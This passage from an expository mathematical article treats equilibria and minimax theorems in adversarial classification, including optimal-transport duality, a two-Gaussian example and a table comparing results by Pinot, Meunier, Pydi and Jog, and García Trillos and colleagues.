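The second equality is a form of Strassen's theorem in optimal transport. It extends a fact about finite graphs with two kinds of vertices, where the largest matching has as many edges as the smallest set of vertices that touches every edge. The first equality then follows in two steps:

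1. The members of a matched pair can both reach their midpoint, so their guaranteed probabilities of a correct answer sum to at most 1, and the risk is at least the matched mass.
2. Given a closed set $B$, answer 1 at every input within $\varepsilon$ of $B$ and 0 elsewhere. Class-1 points in $B$ are then safe. An attacker can make a class-0 point look like class 1 only if it lies within $2\varepsilon$ of $B$. The risk is therefore at most the expression in brackets.

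An attacker who commits first can move every matched pair to its midpoint and force an error equal to the matched mass, so the value is the same whoever moves first. In the three-point example, half of the middle point's mass is matched with each neighbour, so the value is $\tfrac12$.

For equally likely classes this is the formula $\tfrac12(1-D_\varepsilon(p_0,p_1))$ from 2019. *Adversarial Classification* (2020) extends the duality to arbitrary class weights and uses it to certify optimal classifiers: if a matching has the same mass as a classifier's risk, neither can be improved. Pydi and Jog write the general case with class 0 being $T\ge1$ times as likely as class 1:

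$$R^*=\frac1{T+1}\Big[1-\inf_{q\le Tp_0}D_\varepsilon(q,p_1)\Big].$$

Here $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the input distributions of the classes, and the probability distribution $q$ selects which part of the larger class to match with the smaller one.

Pydi and Jog state this formula for every complete separable metric space, but it requires that any two points have a midpoint. In a space of just two points at distance 1, one from each class and equally likely, the formula gives a risk of $\tfrac12$ when $\varepsilon=0.5$, because the points are exactly $2\varepsilon$ apart. But the attacker can't move either point, because the space contains nothing between them, so the true optimal risk is 0. Every normed vector space has midpoints, so $\mathbb R^d$ is unaffected.

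### Two Gaussians

Some games have an equilibrium in which neither player randomizes at all. For example, suppose both classes are equally likely, inputs on the line are drawn from Gaussians of variance 1 centred at −1 for class 0 and at 1 for class 1, and $\varepsilon=0.5$. In one such equilibrium, the classifier predicts class 1 for inputs above 0 and class 0 otherwise, and the attacker shifts every class 0 input right by 0.5 and every class 1 input left by 0.5.

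After the shift, the centres are at −0.5 and 0.5, and the cut at 0 is still the best classifier. Against that cut, no attack does better than moving every input as far as possible towards the other side. Neither player gains by deviating. The risk is

$$\Phi(-0.5)\approx0.309,$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, compared with $\Phi(-1)\approx0.159$ without an attack. The matching pairs each class-0 input that it uses with the class-1 input exactly 1 to its right, and covers about 61.7% of each class.

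Pinot and colleagues draw an equilibrium of this kind and call it "pathological (and trivial)". They object that the attacker moves every input, including those already misclassified and those too far from the boundary for an attack to work. They consider this unrealistic for an attacker who has limited queries or wants to avoid detection.

With any positive mass penalty, this is no longer an equilibrium. The attacker facing the cut at 0 then moves only the correctly labelled inputs within 0.5 of it, so the strip from 0 to 0.5 contains only class 0 and the strip from −0.5 to 0 only class 1. The cut at 0 still has an error of 0.309 on the attacked data, but swapping the labels in the two strips would reduce it to 0.067. Without the penalty, the attacker can also move inputs that are farther from the cut, and their presence keeps the cut at 0 optimal.

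Any positive penalty, however small, thus removes the equilibrium, but randomizing can lower the penalized risk by at most $\lambda(1-\lambda)$. If $\lambda=0.01$, a mixture improves on the best deterministic classifier by less than 0.01.

Pinot and colleagues draw two wider conclusions. One is that an attacker who commits first, and so needs an attack that transfers between classifiers, always does strictly worse than one who responds to a known classifier. The absence of an equilibrium doesn't prove this, because the two values can be equal even when one player has no optimal strategy. The conclusion is false in the free game, because the shift of the two Gaussians is both the best attack to commit to and a best reply to the optimal classifier.

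A classifier with the lowest worst-case risk doesn't have to be the best reply to the attack its opponent chooses. For example, the constant classifier in the three-point example keeps its risk of $\tfrac12$ under every attack. In the penalized game, retraining against one attack does leave the classifier vulnerable to another, but it also doesn't follow that no deterministic defence can hold up against every attack, or that adversarial training can never be perfect.

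### Mixed and approximate equilibria

Meunier and colleagues consider a game without a penalty in which both players may randomize. The classifier draws from a distribution $\mu$ over a given set of classifiers, and the attacker chooses a distribution $Q$ of attacked data, splitting points if that helps. The expected loss is linear in $\mu$ and linear in $Q$. The permitted distributions $Q$ form a convex set that is also compact, which here means that every sequence of attacks has a subsequence converging to a permitted attack. Under these conditions a minimax theorem shows that both orders of play have the same value:

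$$\inf_\mu\max_Q\;\mathbb E[\text{loss}]=\max_Q\inf_\mu\;\mathbb E[\text{loss}].$$

The theorem covers any number of classes and any bounded loss that is upper semicontinuous in the input, which means the loss at a limit point is at least as high as the limit of the losses. The zero-one loss of a neural network with continuous activations qualifies if ties count as errors.

An optimal attack always exists. An optimal mixture may not exist, but for every $\delta>0$ some mixture comes within $\delta$ of the value and forms a $\delta$-approximate equilibrium with the optimal attack. If an optimal mixture exists, it forms an exact equilibrium with that attack. Every finite set of classifiers has an optimal mixture. For infinite sets, Meunier and colleagues prove that one exists when the set is compact and the loss is lower semicontinuous in the classifier's parameters. The zero-one loss is rarely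 lower semicontinuous when the output varies continuously with the parameters, because a tie counts as an error, while parameters arbitrarily close to those that produce the tie can give the correct label.

Against a fixed attack, some deterministic classifier does at least as well as any mixture, so letting the classifier randomize doesn't change the value of the game in which the attacker commits first. With deterministic classifiers, the attacker-first value is the randomized optimum and the classifier-first value is the deterministic optimum, so the two differ by the randomization gap. A deterministic classifier can be part of an equilibrium with a mass-splitting attacker only if that gap is zero. No such equilibrium exists, for example, in the equal-mass triangle with three classes, where the gap is positive.

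The motivating example of Meunier and colleagues has the same three points as above, with masses $\tfrac14$, $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac14$ at −1, 0 and 1, but $\varepsilon=1$. Only two classifiers are allowed, one that outputs 1 to the left of −0.5 and one that outputs 1 to the right of 0.5. Each has adversarial risk 1. An even mixture of them has risk $\tfrac34$ and is the classifier's equilibrium strategy. The attacker's equilibrium strategy is to move both outer points to 0 and half of the mass at 0 to each side.

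Randomization is needed there because only two classifiers are allowed. A constant classifier has risk $\tfrac12$. When all classifiers are allowed, the attacker can force an error of $\tfrac12$ without any splitting by moving both outer points to 0 and leaving the middle point in place. The unrestricted game therefore has a pure equilibrium even when attacks must be maps.

Meunier and colleagues also give a method for finding a nearly optimal mixture of a finite set of $L$ classifiers. In each round, it finds a best attack on the current mixture, measures each classifier's loss under it, and moves probability away from the classifiers with higher losses. If the attacks are exact and losses lie between 0 and 1, the best mixture found in $T$ rounds is within $2\sqrt{L/T}$ of the optimum. With ten classifiers, this bound requires 400,000 rounds to guarantee an error of at most 0.01. Finding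 a best attack is also NP-hard in general.

One test of the method used ten random linear classifiers and data with one class centred at the origin and the other split between two clusters on either side of it. The best mixture had lower adversarial risk than the best single classifier when $\varepsilon$ was above 2. As in the three-point example, the comparison covers only a fixed set of classifiers and their mixtures.

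Pydi and Jog prove that an exact equilibrium exists in $\mathbb R^d$ for two classes and unrestricted deterministic classifiers. Their proof uses the submodular inequality for the mass of enlarged sets, which makes that mass a "2-alternating capacity". Huber and Strassen studied such capacities in 1973 to find the best test between two hypotheses when the data may come from any distribution near either one. Here, the attacker picks the two distributions that are hardest to tell apart, and the classifier is the best test between them.

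In more general spaces with midpoints, including infinite-dimensional ones, Pydi and Jog prove that both orders of play have the same value, but not that an optimal decision region exists. They obtain a $\delta$-approximate pure equilibrium for every $\delta>0$, meaning a region and an attack such that neither player can gain more than $\delta$ by deviating. For equally likely classes, they also prove that an optimal attack exists. This attack makes the two attacked distributions as close as possible in total variation distance.

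The saddle point that García Trillos and colleagues establish for randomized classifiers gives an exact equilibrium in spaces where closed bounded sets are compact. When both orders of play have the same value, any optimal classifier and any optimal attack form an equilibrium. For two classes, replacing the randomized classifier in their saddle point with one of its optimal threshold classifiers therefore gives an equilibrium with a deterministic Borel classifier. This holds for every data distribution, provided that the attack is unpenalized and may split mass.

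Their theorem also covers the penalized game, because under a mild compactness condition it allows any penalty for moving an input from $x$ to $x'$ that is symmetric, lower semicontinuous and zero when $x'=x$. Both 2020 penalties qualify when combined with the limit $\varepsilon$. Pinot and colleagues had left open whether their game has an equilibrium when both players randomize. It has one if all randomized Borel classifiers are allowed.

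Equilibria also help in analysing the smooth surrogate losses that replace the zero-one loss in training. Once the attack is fixed, the classifier's problem again separates into one problem per input. *The Consistency of Adversarial Training for Binary Classification* (2022) uses minimax theorems to rewrite the adversarial loss in this pointwise way. The minimax theorem for surrogate losses comes from *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, and *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) relies on the same kind of duality.

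### The theorems and their assumptions

In the table, "maps" means that the attacker sends each labelled input to one place, and "split" means that the attacker may divide an input's mass among several places. All the attacks obey the limit $\varepsilon$, except that García Trillos and colleagues also allow more general charges.

| Work | Charge for attacking | Attacker | Classifiers | Classes | Result |
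|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinot and colleagues | By mass or distance moved | Maps | Signs of continuous functions | 2 | No pure equilibrium, and a mixture beats each classifier that has attackable inputs |
| Meunier and colleagues | None | Split | Mixtures over a given set | Any number | Approximate equilibrium, exact if an optimal mixture exists |
| Pydi and Jog, in $\mathbb R^d$ | None | Split | All deterministic | 2 | Exact equilibrium |
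| Pydi and Jog, in spaces with midpoints | None | Split | All deterministic | 2 | Approximate equilibrium |
| García Trillos and colleagues | None, or any that meets their conditions | Split | All randomized | Any number | Exact equilibrium |
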